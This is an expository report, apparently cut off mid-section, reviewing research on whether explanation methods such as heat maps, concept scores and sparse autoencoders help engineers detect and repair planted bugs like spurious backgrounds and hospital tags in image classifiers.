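# Do Explanations of Model Behaviour Help Engineers Repair Models?

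## Bugs, explanations and what counts as a repair

A machine-learning model gets most of its behaviour from data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. A neural network that sorts photographs, for example, contains many adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes them until the network's answers match the labels on a set of example photographs. When the trained network makes a mistake, there is usually no faulty line of code to find. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, which give some account of why a model produced a particular output. People want these methods largely for debugging. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 survey of deployed explanation systems, which found that the typical user was an engineer debugging a model, not a layperson. It is less clear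 whether the explanations help engineers improve their models.

In one of the best-known demonstrations, from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They trained a simple model on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever the picture contained snow or had a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

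They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a wolf without snow, which the model labelled a husky, and a husky on snow, which it labelled a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing the ten pictures with explanations from LIME, the method the paper introduced, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the prediction. The number of students who trusted the model fell from ten to three, and the number who named the snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

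Those are large shifts, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Some of the gain may come from the second look, or from students hearing the same question again and suspecting a trick question. Nearly half of the students had noticed the snow without help, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the sample was small.

The experiment nonetheless helped to make debugging a standard argument for explanations. The paper argued that explanations are particularly helpful for working out how to make an untrustworthy model trustworthy, and in 2023 Chen and Talwalkar's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* listed spotting misleading cues among the things that explanations "are thought" to do for developers. But the students in the experiment only judged a model and did not have to change it. A separate experiment in the same paper, on text, did include retraining.

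### Three places for a bug

In this report, a bug is a defect in the training data, the model or its inputs that makes the model err or learn a wrong association. The definition follows *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), which sorts bugs by where the defect is.

The snow is a data bug. So is a collection of bird photographs that all have blue sky behind them, because a model can learn from it that blue sky means "bird". Cues like these, which predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task, are called spurious signals. A model bug is in the weights. For example, a coding error might reset some of them to their untrained starting values even though the data are fine. A test-time bug is in the input the model receives once it is in use, as when the deployed system prepares photographs differently from the way the engineers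 prepared the training photographs.

The location of a bug determines where the repair must be made. For example, adding new pictures of huskies in snow to the training data will not repair a network if a script has overwritten its weights.

### The snow bug under four kinds of explanation

Suppose an engineer takes over the wolf classifier, knows nothing about its training, and has just seen it label a husky as a wolf. The kind of explanation the engineer gets considerably affects what they learn from the error.

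LIME is a feature attribution method, which means it scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. It cuts the photograph into patches, greys out random selections of them, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then finds numbers *w* for which the sum *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … comes close to those outputs, where *z* is 1 for a visible patch and 0 for a greyed-out one. Copies close to the original photograph count for more in the fit. Patches with a large *w* pushed the model towards "wolf". Other attribution methods score each pixel by how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Drawn over the photograph, the scores form a heat map, or saliency map, and here the snow would be highlighted.

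That is a strong hint, but the map shows which region mattered without showing which property of that region did. The classifier also responded to light backgrounds in general, and a map would look much the same whether the classifier was relying on snow or brightness. Each map also covers only one photograph, so the engineer has to look through many of them before concluding anything about wolves as a class. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) set out to remove this limitation in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

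Their alternative is a concept explanation, which measures how much an output depends on a property that people can name. It works on the network's activations. A network processes an image in layers, and an activation is the list of numbers that it computes at one layer for one input. A list of numbers is also a point in a space with many dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable properties. To find the direction for snow, the engineer collects some snowy pictures (Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with 30) and some random ones, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to the dividing boundary is the snow direction. The engineer then checks, for each wolf photograph, whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the model's score for "wolf":

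snow score = (wolf photographs where the step raises the "wolf" score) ÷ (all wolf photographs)

Any set of pictures yields a direction, which may be meaningless, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from one half. The result covers the whole class in one number, but the engineer has to think of a concept, such as snow, before testing it.

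Example-based explanations don't require anyone to guess a concept. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a technique from statistics to trace a prediction back to the training examples most responsible for it. For the misjudged husky, these would presumably be pictures of wolves in snow. The engineer still has to notice what the pictures have in common, and might see the grey fur before the background. But this kind of explanation leads the engineer directly to the training set, where the bug is.

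A mechanistic explanation accounts for the output in terms of the network's internal parts. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) used a set of 24,576 for one image model. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and people interpret it by looking at the images that activate it most. They can also change a feature's strength while the model runs, which is one form of steering. When Stevens and colleagues turned down a "blue feathers" feature for a picture of a blue jay, the model's prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Our engineer could look for a snow feature, turn it off, and see whether "wolf" becomes "husky". If it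 does, the engineer has evidence that snow caused the error, not just that it was in the picture.

### From noticing a failure to checking a fix

Finding that an image classifier relies on snow in the background is a diagnosis. A repair is a change to the data, weights, training or inputs that has been shown to remove the bug without serious harm elsewhere. To repair a model, an engineer has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, choose a change and check the result.

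Noticing a bug can be the hard part of fixing it. If the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, the wolves stand in snow there too, and the classifier labels nearly all the photographs correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the answer in both the training and validation data. Accuracy figures would not reveal this, but a list of influential inputs with "patient ID" at the top would, even for a correct prediction.

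Once the engineer knows the cause, they could photograph huskies in snow and retrain the model, cut the backgrounds out of every picture, or switch off the snow feature each time the model runs. A heat map does not help them choose among these repairs. They then have to test the repaired model on huskies in snow, wolves on grass, and everything else it is supposed to do.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to reduce an image model's reliance on backgrounds by switching off features associated with them. The model, CLIP, was trained on pictures paired with text. The team tested it on Waterbirds, composite pictures that place land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. CLIP got 22.43% right on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. The team picked out sparse autoencoder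 (SAE) features that were more active with one type of background than with the other, and the pictures that activated those features most did show the expected backgrounds. Setting the features to zero at the best layer raised accuracy on the worst group to 24.61%. When the team accepted a drop of up to 4% in the other groups, the best figure was 36.6%. The team had a plausible cause and a direct way to act on it, but the model still got most of the pictures in the worst group wrong.

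Their method did better against another fault. CLIP can misidentify an object if someone writes the name of a different object across the picture. Suppressing the features for written text raised accuracy on one set of such pictures from 54% to 79%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.7 percentage points. Joseph and colleagues suspect that a diffuse property like a background becomes entangled with other features as the image passes through the network. An explanation can help an engineer with one step of a repair without helping with the next.

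### Faithful explanations and useful ones

Researchers have mostly graded explanations on qualities other than their usefulness for repairs. One is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. A heat map that highlights a patch of snow is plausible because the story makes sense to us, but that is not evidence that the network relied on the snow. A better test is to hide parts of the image. If the heat map is right, hiding the snow should change the answer, and hiding a patch that scored near zero should not. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong about some inputs, and it is more sensible to ask whether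 it is faithful enough for the job.

Actionability is how far an explanation leads to a concrete decision that improves the outcome. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) divides it into how specific the action is and how much evidence there is that the action works. "The model may be relying on backgrounds" scores low on both. "Add these 200 photographs of huskies in snow and retrain", reported with the model's accuracy before and after retraining, would score high.

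An explanation can help users without accurately describing the model's reasoning, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights would be unrelated to the model's reasoning. Orgad and colleagues give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of a finding that a developer with a failing model cannot use, even if it is accurate. Rachum and colleagues expect some explanations to do harm by drawing attention to a real symptom that did not cause the failure.

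### What makes a test fair

When nobody knows the right answer, it is hard to tell whether a plausible explanation is correct. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (Marks, 2025) describes an experiment in which saliency maps for an untrained network with random weights looked just as compelling as those for a trained one. Planting a bug avoids this problem because the researchers then know the right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues had put the snow there themselves, so three independent readers could mark each of the students' answers right or wrong.

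The other requirement is a no-explanation baseline, which is the result the same person or agent achieves with the same access and effort but without the explanation. Asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute. Chen and Talwalkar describe a study in which professional fraud analysts judged real past transactions, and none of the three explanation methods tested improved their decisions compared with seeing only the model's score. In a second study, which used a stand-in for the task of matching papers to peer reviewers, most participants who saw highlighted text believed it helped, but they made worse decisions than people who did not see it. Neither study involved a repair, but engineers repairing models could misjudge an explanation's usefulness in the same way.

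The baseline also has to be strong. Orgad and colleagues complain that the field has been "grading on a curve" by comparing explanation methods only with one another, when the real alternative is an ordinary technique such as rewording a model's instructions or training it a little further. Marks calls the right comparison a fair fight, in which the baseline gets the same data and access to the model as the explanation method.

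Rachum and colleagues have designed a benchmark, with no results as yet, that puts these pieces together for agents that learn by trial and reward. A coding agent receives a deliberately broken learner and tries to repair it, and the benchmark scores the attempt as

repair score = (performance after repair − performance when broken) ÷ (performance when healthy − performance when broken)

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Take a learner that earns 100 points when healthy, 20 when broken and 80 after the repair. The score is 60/80, or 0.75. If the same coding agent reaches 0.70 with no explanation at all, the explanation deserves credit for 0.05. At the other extreme, the coding agent gets a plain description of the bug, an oracle explanation, which gives a rough idea of the most that any explanation could add. Rachum and colleagues expect repairs to fall short sometimes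 even then, since carrying out a fix can be harder than knowing what is wrong.

Planted bugs may not resemble the bugs that engineers meet at work. The alternative is a bug that arose on its own and whose cause somebody has since confirmed, for instance by correcting the suspect data, retraining, and seeing the error disappear. Such bugs are more realistic, but they tend to be tied to the details of one project, which can make them difficult to isolate.

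## Explanations tested on deliberately broken image models

Planted bugs let researchers put many explanation methods through the same test with a known answer, though the bugs may be artificial. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues planted bugs in all three places they had identified (training data, weights and inputs) and ran 15 heat-map methods on the broken models.

### Four bugs and fifteen kinds of heat map

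For the data bugs, the team used a small eight-layer network trained on 8,600 photographs to tell birds from dogs. It labelled 94% of the test photographs correctly. To plant a spurious signal, they cut out the animals and pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. After retraining the network, they tested it on the backgrounds alone. It labelled skies "bird" and bamboo forests "dog" 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

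An accurate heat map for this network should highlight the background and leave the animal dark. The team drew that ideal map and used the structural similarity index to measure how closely each method's maps resembled it, averaging over 190 pictures. The index compares two images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1, and maps of random noise scored almost exactly 0. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

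The team also tried a more forgiving target, made by weighting the ideal map with a heat map of the background alone. Every method scored at least 0.78 on this target, and the team concluded that the maps did reveal the background bug. That seems fair for most of the methods, but a high score on this target may only mean that a method treats the background the same way whether or not there is an animal in front of it. VarGrad scored 0.98 on the forgiving target and 0.075 on the ideal map.

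Wrong labels hardly changed the heat maps. The team flipped 10% of the labels in the ordinary bird and dog photographs and retrained the network, which then had 88% test accuracy. They compared its maps for the mislabelled photographs with maps from a network trained on the same photographs with the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This makes sense, because a heat map shows which parts of a photograph the network used, and a wrong label doesn't change where the animal is.

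To imitate a coding error that overwrites weights, the team took VGG-16, a standard network for classifying everyday photographs, and reset its layers to random values one by one, starting at the output end. Several explanation methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps after the upper layers were randomized. These methods trace the output back through the network to the pixels, but they change the usual calculation to keep only positive contributions at each step. After enough steps, the weights in the upper layers make almost no difference to the map, so an engineer could not use it to find a fault in those layers.

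For the test-time bug, the team gave small pictures of clothing to networks trained on something else, such as handwritten digits, and compared the maps with those from a network trained on clothing. The simplest method scores each pixel by how much a slight change to it affects the network's output. With this method, the maps from the digit and clothing networks looked alike, with a similarity of 0.70, but their rankings of pixels by importance were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

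### Would people reject the broken models?

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported some experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at photographs of dogs, a model's breed predictions and the heat maps, then rated whether the model was ready for customers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

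The study used three kinds of heat map. Gradient is the simple method just described. SmoothGrad averages it over many copies of the photograph with random noise added, and Integrated Gradients adds up the pixel sensitivities along a path from a black image to the photograph. The median ratings were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
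| Each breed pasted on its own background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All training labels random | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last two entries in the bottom row may be swapped in the paper, since its appendix gives SmoothGrad a mean of 1.31 there, which is too low for a median of 2. Participants also rejected a model with a reset top layer and a normal model that was given breeds missing from its training data. The paper shows those ratings only in a chart.

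People had little trouble rejecting a model that got the breeds wrong. Asked why, they overwhelmingly cited the wrong predictions and rarely the maps. Random labels are a much cruder bug than the 10% of flipped labels in the earlier test, and anyone who can recognise a familiar breed would notice the errors.

The background bug was harder to detect from the model's predictions because the test photographs had the same pasted backgrounds as the training photographs. Most participants said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues take this as a sign that a map can show a bug without leading people to a reliable decision.

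The Gradient and SmoothGrad heat maps may have helped participants notice a problem with the background model. With these methods, the median rating fell from 4 for the normal model to 2 for the background model, and wrong predictions probably weren't the reason. But every participant saw heat maps, so there is no baseline to compare with, and a pug pasted onto a highway might look suspicious even without a heat map.

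### When nobody knows what to look for

In the 2020 tests, the researchers knew they were looking for a background. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask whether an explanation can reveal a problem that an engineer doesn't know to look for. For example, an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its X-rays, and nobody has told her about the tag.

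Their main example is a network that sorts X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. They planted one of three signals in the "pre-puberty" X-rays: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a slight blur of the background, which people can hardly see. To check that a network really relied on the signal, they added it to X-rays that the network had placed in other age groups:

spurious score = (X-rays that switch to "pre-puberty" when the signal is added) ÷ (X-rays tried)

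A network counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal only if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every age group.

Three measures use pairs of spurious and normal networks to evaluate each heat-map method. The known-signal measure shows how closely the spurious network's map of a tagged X-ray matches an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so a high score is good. The unknown-signal measure shows how similar the two networks' maps of an untagged X-ray are. A high score is bad, since an engineer looking at untagged X-rays would see nothing unusual. The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of a tagged X-ray, and a high score means that a normal network looks as faulty as a spurious one.

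These are the results for bone age, again measured by structural similarity. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
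| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps highlight a tag that the network relies on, but they also highlight a tag that it does not use. When the team compared the normal network's maps of tagged X-rays with the ideal map for the spurious network, Gradient scored 0.56, not far below the 0.65 it scored when the network did rely on the tag. Guided Backpropagation has the highest score in all three rows for the tag, including where a high score is bad, as one would expect of a method that draws much the same map whatever the upper layers contain. None of the methods picked out the blur.

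The unknown-signal scores are harder to interpret. The paper counts them as a failure, but a similarity of 0.37 is weak, so the two networks' maps of untagged X-rays did differ. However, the engineer has only one network, so she can't compare its maps with those of a healthy one, and nothing in a map of an untagged X-ray would point her to a tag.

The 2022 paper put concept explanations through the same three tests. It used TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", which is Kim and colleagues' method for computing scores like the snow score. Suppose *h* is a layer's activation for one X-ray, *f*(*h*) is the network's score for "pre-puberty", and *v* is the direction for a concept such as the tag. TCAV computes

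sensitivity = ∇*f*(*h*) · *v*

and counts the pre-puberty X-rays for which this is positive. For ordinary concepts, the team used the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects to judge a child's age, such as the wrist and the finger joints.

TCAV indicated reliance on the tag or the stripes when the team tested for them specifically, but it struggled to detect the blur even when they tested for it. It raised fewer false alarms than heat maps, because it did not show normal networks relying on the planted signals. When the team tested only for parts of the hand, however, the scores for spurious and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. An engineer who doesn't think to test for the tag will therefore see only sensible anatomical concepts, with no sign that the model also relies on it.

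Having software propose the concepts did not help much. Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into candidate concepts. The segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested, and ACE was ineffective for stripes and blur. Rankings of influential training examples had a similar weakness, since an engineer could learn about tags from them only by starting with a tagged X-ray.

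### Two hundred people, half a warning

The 2022 user study included the baseline that the 2020 study lacked. Two hundred people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same 1-to-5 scale. Only one of the two groups received a warning about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, influential training examples, or the predictions alone. The table gives the median ratings, and asterisks mark effects that the paper reports as statistically significant.

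| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential examples | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the spurious model a 4, and people who saw any of the explanations gave it a 3. Adebayo and colleagues do not count this as rejection, since 3 is the middle of the scale. People who saw influential examples also gave the normal model a 3, so their ratings did not distinguish it from the spurious one. People who saw heat maps or TCAV still gave the normal model a 4, so these explanations do seem to have made them a little warier of the spurious model, though probably not enough to stop a company from releasing it.

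Among people who were warned, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model, giving it a median rating of 2. The warning alone did not help, as warned people who saw only predictions rated the spurious model higher than the normal one.

### A heat map made from the answer

Perhaps these heat maps were just too hard to read or too inaccurate. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested this by including an oracle heat map, drawn from the correct answer. They recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and divided them into seven groups.

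Participants chose between two models for detecting buses and trains. One had been trained on correct labels, and the other on pictures in which cars, vans and trucks stood in for buses and trains, which made it a car detector. Participants studied 32 example pictures with both models' predictions and answered 15 questions about which model would do better, mostly on individual pictures. The oracle followed simple rules for what to highlight, and the difference between its maps for the two models was always enough to identify the right choice.

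People without explanations chose correctly 67.8% of the time. People who had the oracle maps throughout scored 75.6%, which was not a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.249). People who saw SmoothGrad maps only with the examples scored 80.0%, but those who also had them during the questions scored 48.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Neither SmoothGrad result passed the study's strict threshold for significance, although the drop came close.

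The groups had about six people each, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The oracle's advantage was roughly seven extra correct answers out of 90. The result still rules out the idea that a heat map containing the answer makes the choice obvious. Participants interpreted the oracle maps in very different ways, even though the rules behind them were simple.

The oracle did seem to help people describe the bug. Of those who saw it, 41.7% mentioned that one model mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 16.7% of those who saw no explanations and 12.5% of those who saw real heat maps. These percentages are uncertain because there were so few participants, but they suggest that people can get closer to identifying the cause without making better decisions.

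In another task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer. The useful pattern was that blurring did not change a "no bus or train" answer. Of the people without explanations, 83.3% described this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those who saw real heat maps. One person who had seen heat maps thought the model "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern". The maps may have distracted people from a pattern they could have learned from the predictions alone.

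### Bright watermarks and unused artefacts

More recent experiments have made the false-alarm problem look worse. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark helped to tell the animals apart. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it was no help. The third had no watermarks.

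The networks trained on the lopsided version learned the shortcut. Their ability to separate dogs from cats, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. Yet their heat maps did not look very different from those of the other networks, although they should have. All five methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, even for networks whose training pictures had no watermarks.

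Clark and colleagues calculated how much each factor explained of the variation in the importance that explanation methods gave the watermark. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a useful or useless clue in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge filter, which uses only the photograph and no network, produced similar maps. When the team reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had the large numbers, but kept the pictures otherwise the same, several methods gave the watermark less importance than its surroundings.

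A heat map may therefore highlight a watermark because watermarks are bright. Clark and colleagues want researchers to re-examine earlier successes in which the spurious signal also stood out. The snow in the husky experiment stands out too, but that experiment used LIME, which works by hiding patches of the image and was not among the five methods they tested. They also point out that a network may use a harmless watermark to subtract it from the picture and recognise the animal better. An engineer who mistook this for a shortcut and tried to remove it could make the network worse.

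Their study was limited to one type of network and the default settings of each method, and it did not measure how much importance the animals themselves received. The choice of method can greatly affect the results. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the 2020 background test with aeroplanes on coasts and cats in bedrooms. Maps from Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.25 to the true background cue, while maps from a variant that also adds noise and squares the results reached 0.81.

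It is hard to know in advance which method to trust, because the usual check of deleting the highlighted parts can mislead. In one example from He and colleagues, deleting words at random lowered a model's confidence by 88%, while deleting the words that two heat-map methods ranked highest lowered it by only 72%. They instead train a network gradually to respond to a small planted trigger and check whether the heat map increasingly highlights the trigger as the network learns it. The variant that did well on backgrounds also beat Integrated Gradients in these tests. However, they did not run the background test on a healthy network, so it does not measure false alarms.

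Concept scores have also come to look less reliable. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artefact, then audited it with images in which the artefact often appeared with melanoma. The classifier could not have learned to rely on the artefact, so the artefact's importance should have been zero. But scores based on concept directions, including the kind that TCAV uses, stayed high and varied erratically as the team strengthened the link between artefact and melanoma.

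The likely cause is that a concept can have a direction in the activations even if the network does not use the concept for its answer. The early layers of the clean classifier encoded the artefact, and later layers filtered it out. If the artefact is also correlated with melanoma in the audit images, the two are easy to confuse. The 2022 study found few false alarms with TCAV, perhaps because it did not deliberately vary this correlation.

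Rane and colleagues propose ICON, a method that estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, after allowing for the other concepts and the correct diagnosis. ICON gave the unused artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. For classifiers trained with the artefact in more and more of the melanoma images, the artefact's share at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. ICON also reports how much variation none of the concepts explains. A large remainder is a sign that the engineer's list may be missing something, and TCAV offers no such sign in the case of the unknown tag. The engineer still has to work out what is missing, and part of the remainder may come from listed concepts that the network encodes in a way ICON cannot capture.

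Even an accurate concept explanation helps only if someone sees that the concept is a bad one. In *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), 59 people without special expertise judged a simulated AI that decided whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The explanation for each decision was five other images that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was apparently using the background, which is irrelevant to the danger. The instructions had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images.

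Participants gave the AI an average of 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that was not significant. Only five of the 59 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred the same background every time. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged whether the images matched on features relevant to danger, without considering which features the AI was using. Experts might do better, but the repetition was also much more obvious in this study than it would be in practice.

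### Small models, few engineers

Most participants in these studies were not engineers with a model to fix. Of the 200 participants in 2022, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. Nobody was working on their own model or data. An engineer who has spent months with a hospital's X-rays might recognise the meaning of a highlighted tag at once. Dog breeds are also easy to check by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge may be why people relied so much on the predictions. Someone who can't tell whether a prediction is right would need an explanation more, but would also find it harder to judge.

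The models were small too. The dog-breed classifier in the 2020 user study had around 24 million weights, and the bird and dog network had only eight layers. A study by He and colleagues compared networks with between 2 and 24 million weights and found that size affected the accuracy of heat maps less than the complexity of the images did. This gives some reassurance that the findings apply to larger models, but the range of sizes tested was narrow.

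The planted signals are fairly realistic. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists real cases in which medical models learned to rely on surgical skin markings, chest drains or the left and right markers on X-rays, all of which resemble the hospital tag. It also describes models that exploit cues people cannot easily see, including traces of a patient's sex or age. The blur is more like these cues, and the explanations performed worst on it.

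Defenders of explanations can reply that the tests are unfair, because explanations can confirm a suspected bug though they may not discover an unknown one. Adebayo and colleagues partly agree. They advise engineers who suspect that a model relies on a visible signal to compute heat maps for images that contain it, or to test it as a concept. The best evidence for this is the median of 2 from people who had both a warning and TCAV scores. The watermark experiment makes the advice look weaker for heat maps, since heat maps may highlight the suspected signal whether or not the model uses it.

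An engineer who suspects that a network relies on a tag can use a simpler test, which takes an afternoon: add the tag to other X-rays and count how many predictions change. The researchers used this test, rather than explanations, to establish that their own networks relied on the tag. Concept scores have a clearer advantage for properties that are easy to find examples of but difficult to add to a picture, such as a patient's age.

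## Practitioners looking for bugs with explanation tools

Most participants in those experiments judged models that the researchers gave them. An engineer debugging a model also has to decide where to look and what counts as a problem. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) studied this more open-ended search in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*. They gave 18 machine-learning practitioners a faulty image classifier, several kinds of explanation and an hour to work out what was wrong.

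### The woodpecker and the cactus

The Delft University of Technology team first interviewed practitioners about how they would check a model. They then showed people mock-ups of an interface and revised it after each session. The result was a design probe, a working prototype for learning how people might use a new technology.

For single photographs, the probe showed SmoothGrad heat maps. For whole classes, it listed concepts found by a method called SECA. SECA draws heat maps for a sample of test photographs, and crowd workers then name what they see in the highlighted areas, such as "cactus" or "green body". Simple statistics pick out the names, or combinations of names, that go with each prediction. If the model labels 100 photographs "gila woodpecker" and 20 of them have the cactus, "cactus" scores 20% for that class. Unlike TCAV, SECA doesn't require anyone to think of a concept in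 advance. But it depends on the heat maps, so it will also pick up anything they highlight by mistake.

Participants could also search for photographs with a particular feature, see which species the model confused with each other, and read a page on what bird experts look for in each species.

In the scenario, an intern had built a classifier for ten species of birds and then left. Participants had to say whether the company could release it and, if not, what to improve and how. The team had planted several bugs through their choice of photographs. Every gila woodpecker in the training set appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did, but some of the test photographs had no cactus. The pine grosbeaks in the training set were red males, although the females are yellow. Hooded mergansers appeared with water in both the training and test photographs, so the model recognised them correctly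 for the wrong reason.

Participants earned one point for identifying a bug and a relevant correction, and half a point for the bug alone. The average score was 3.5, experienced participants found up to seven bugs, and the team judged that two thirds of the practitioners had succeeded. Three people with a lot of computer-vision experience found fewer than two bugs, mostly because they did not want to debug by looking at the model's features. The paper's charts leave these three out, and it is unclear whether the average includes them.

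### Good searches and bad ones

Participants combined explanations to understand the model's errors with grosbeaks, for example. The table of errors showed that the model often misclassified female grosbeaks as American goldfinches, which are also yellow. The concept lists showed that the model used red to recognise grosbeaks. Participants then looked at the one goldfinch misclassified as a grosbeak and saw that the picture's brightness made the bird look reddish. The concept lists could not have shown them this because they did not cover brightness. The experts' page also included a hint about the colours of males and females.

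Five participants proposed adding classes, such as separate ones for male and female grosbeaks. Three others blamed how the photographs had been prepared, for example at a resolution too low to tell similar species apart. The team left repairs for future work, so nobody tested these ideas, and they might not have worked. If the training set contained only male grosbeaks, for instance, splitting the class would achieve nothing until someone added photographs of females.

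In one failed search, a participant looked at a few images and decided that the model relied too much on colour for most species. They looked at more species, saw colour playing a role there too, and took this as proof. Balayn and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. The idea was partly right, since the model did rely on red for grosbeaks and green for parakeets. But the participant never worked out which colours caused which errors, and did not look for other bugs. Looking for green birds that the model did not call parakeets would have been a better test.

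Other participants settled on a cause after seeing very few heat maps and designed corrections for the wrong bugs. Some assumed that the highlighted features must be sensible if the photograph was correctly labelled and bad if it was mislabelled. They reconsidered when the researchers warned them. Only two of the 18 asked how the heat maps were computed.

Participants rarely looked for bugs behind correct predictions, such as reliance on the water around the mergansers, unless a researcher prompted them. A few came across such bugs while investigating something else, or noticed "water" or "branch" while browsing the concept lists. Engineers can find unexpected spurious signals this way, but it takes some luck.

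It is hard to say how much the explanations contributed, because every participant had them. Balayn and colleagues report that participants checked their ideas more often and proposed more precise corrections than people in the earlier interviews, who had few explanations. But those interviews were about a different, hypothetical model. Participants may also have got much of their help from the error table and the experts' page. For example, someone who knows that female grosbeaks are yellow and sees the model getting yellow grosbeaks wrong may not need a heat map to identify the problem.

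### A spike at age 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), found much weaker results with tables of data. They asked six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a dataset of incomes from the 1994 US census. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data, a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and plots explaining the model.

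Six of them had a generalized additive model, or GAM, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(education) + *f*₃(working hours) + …

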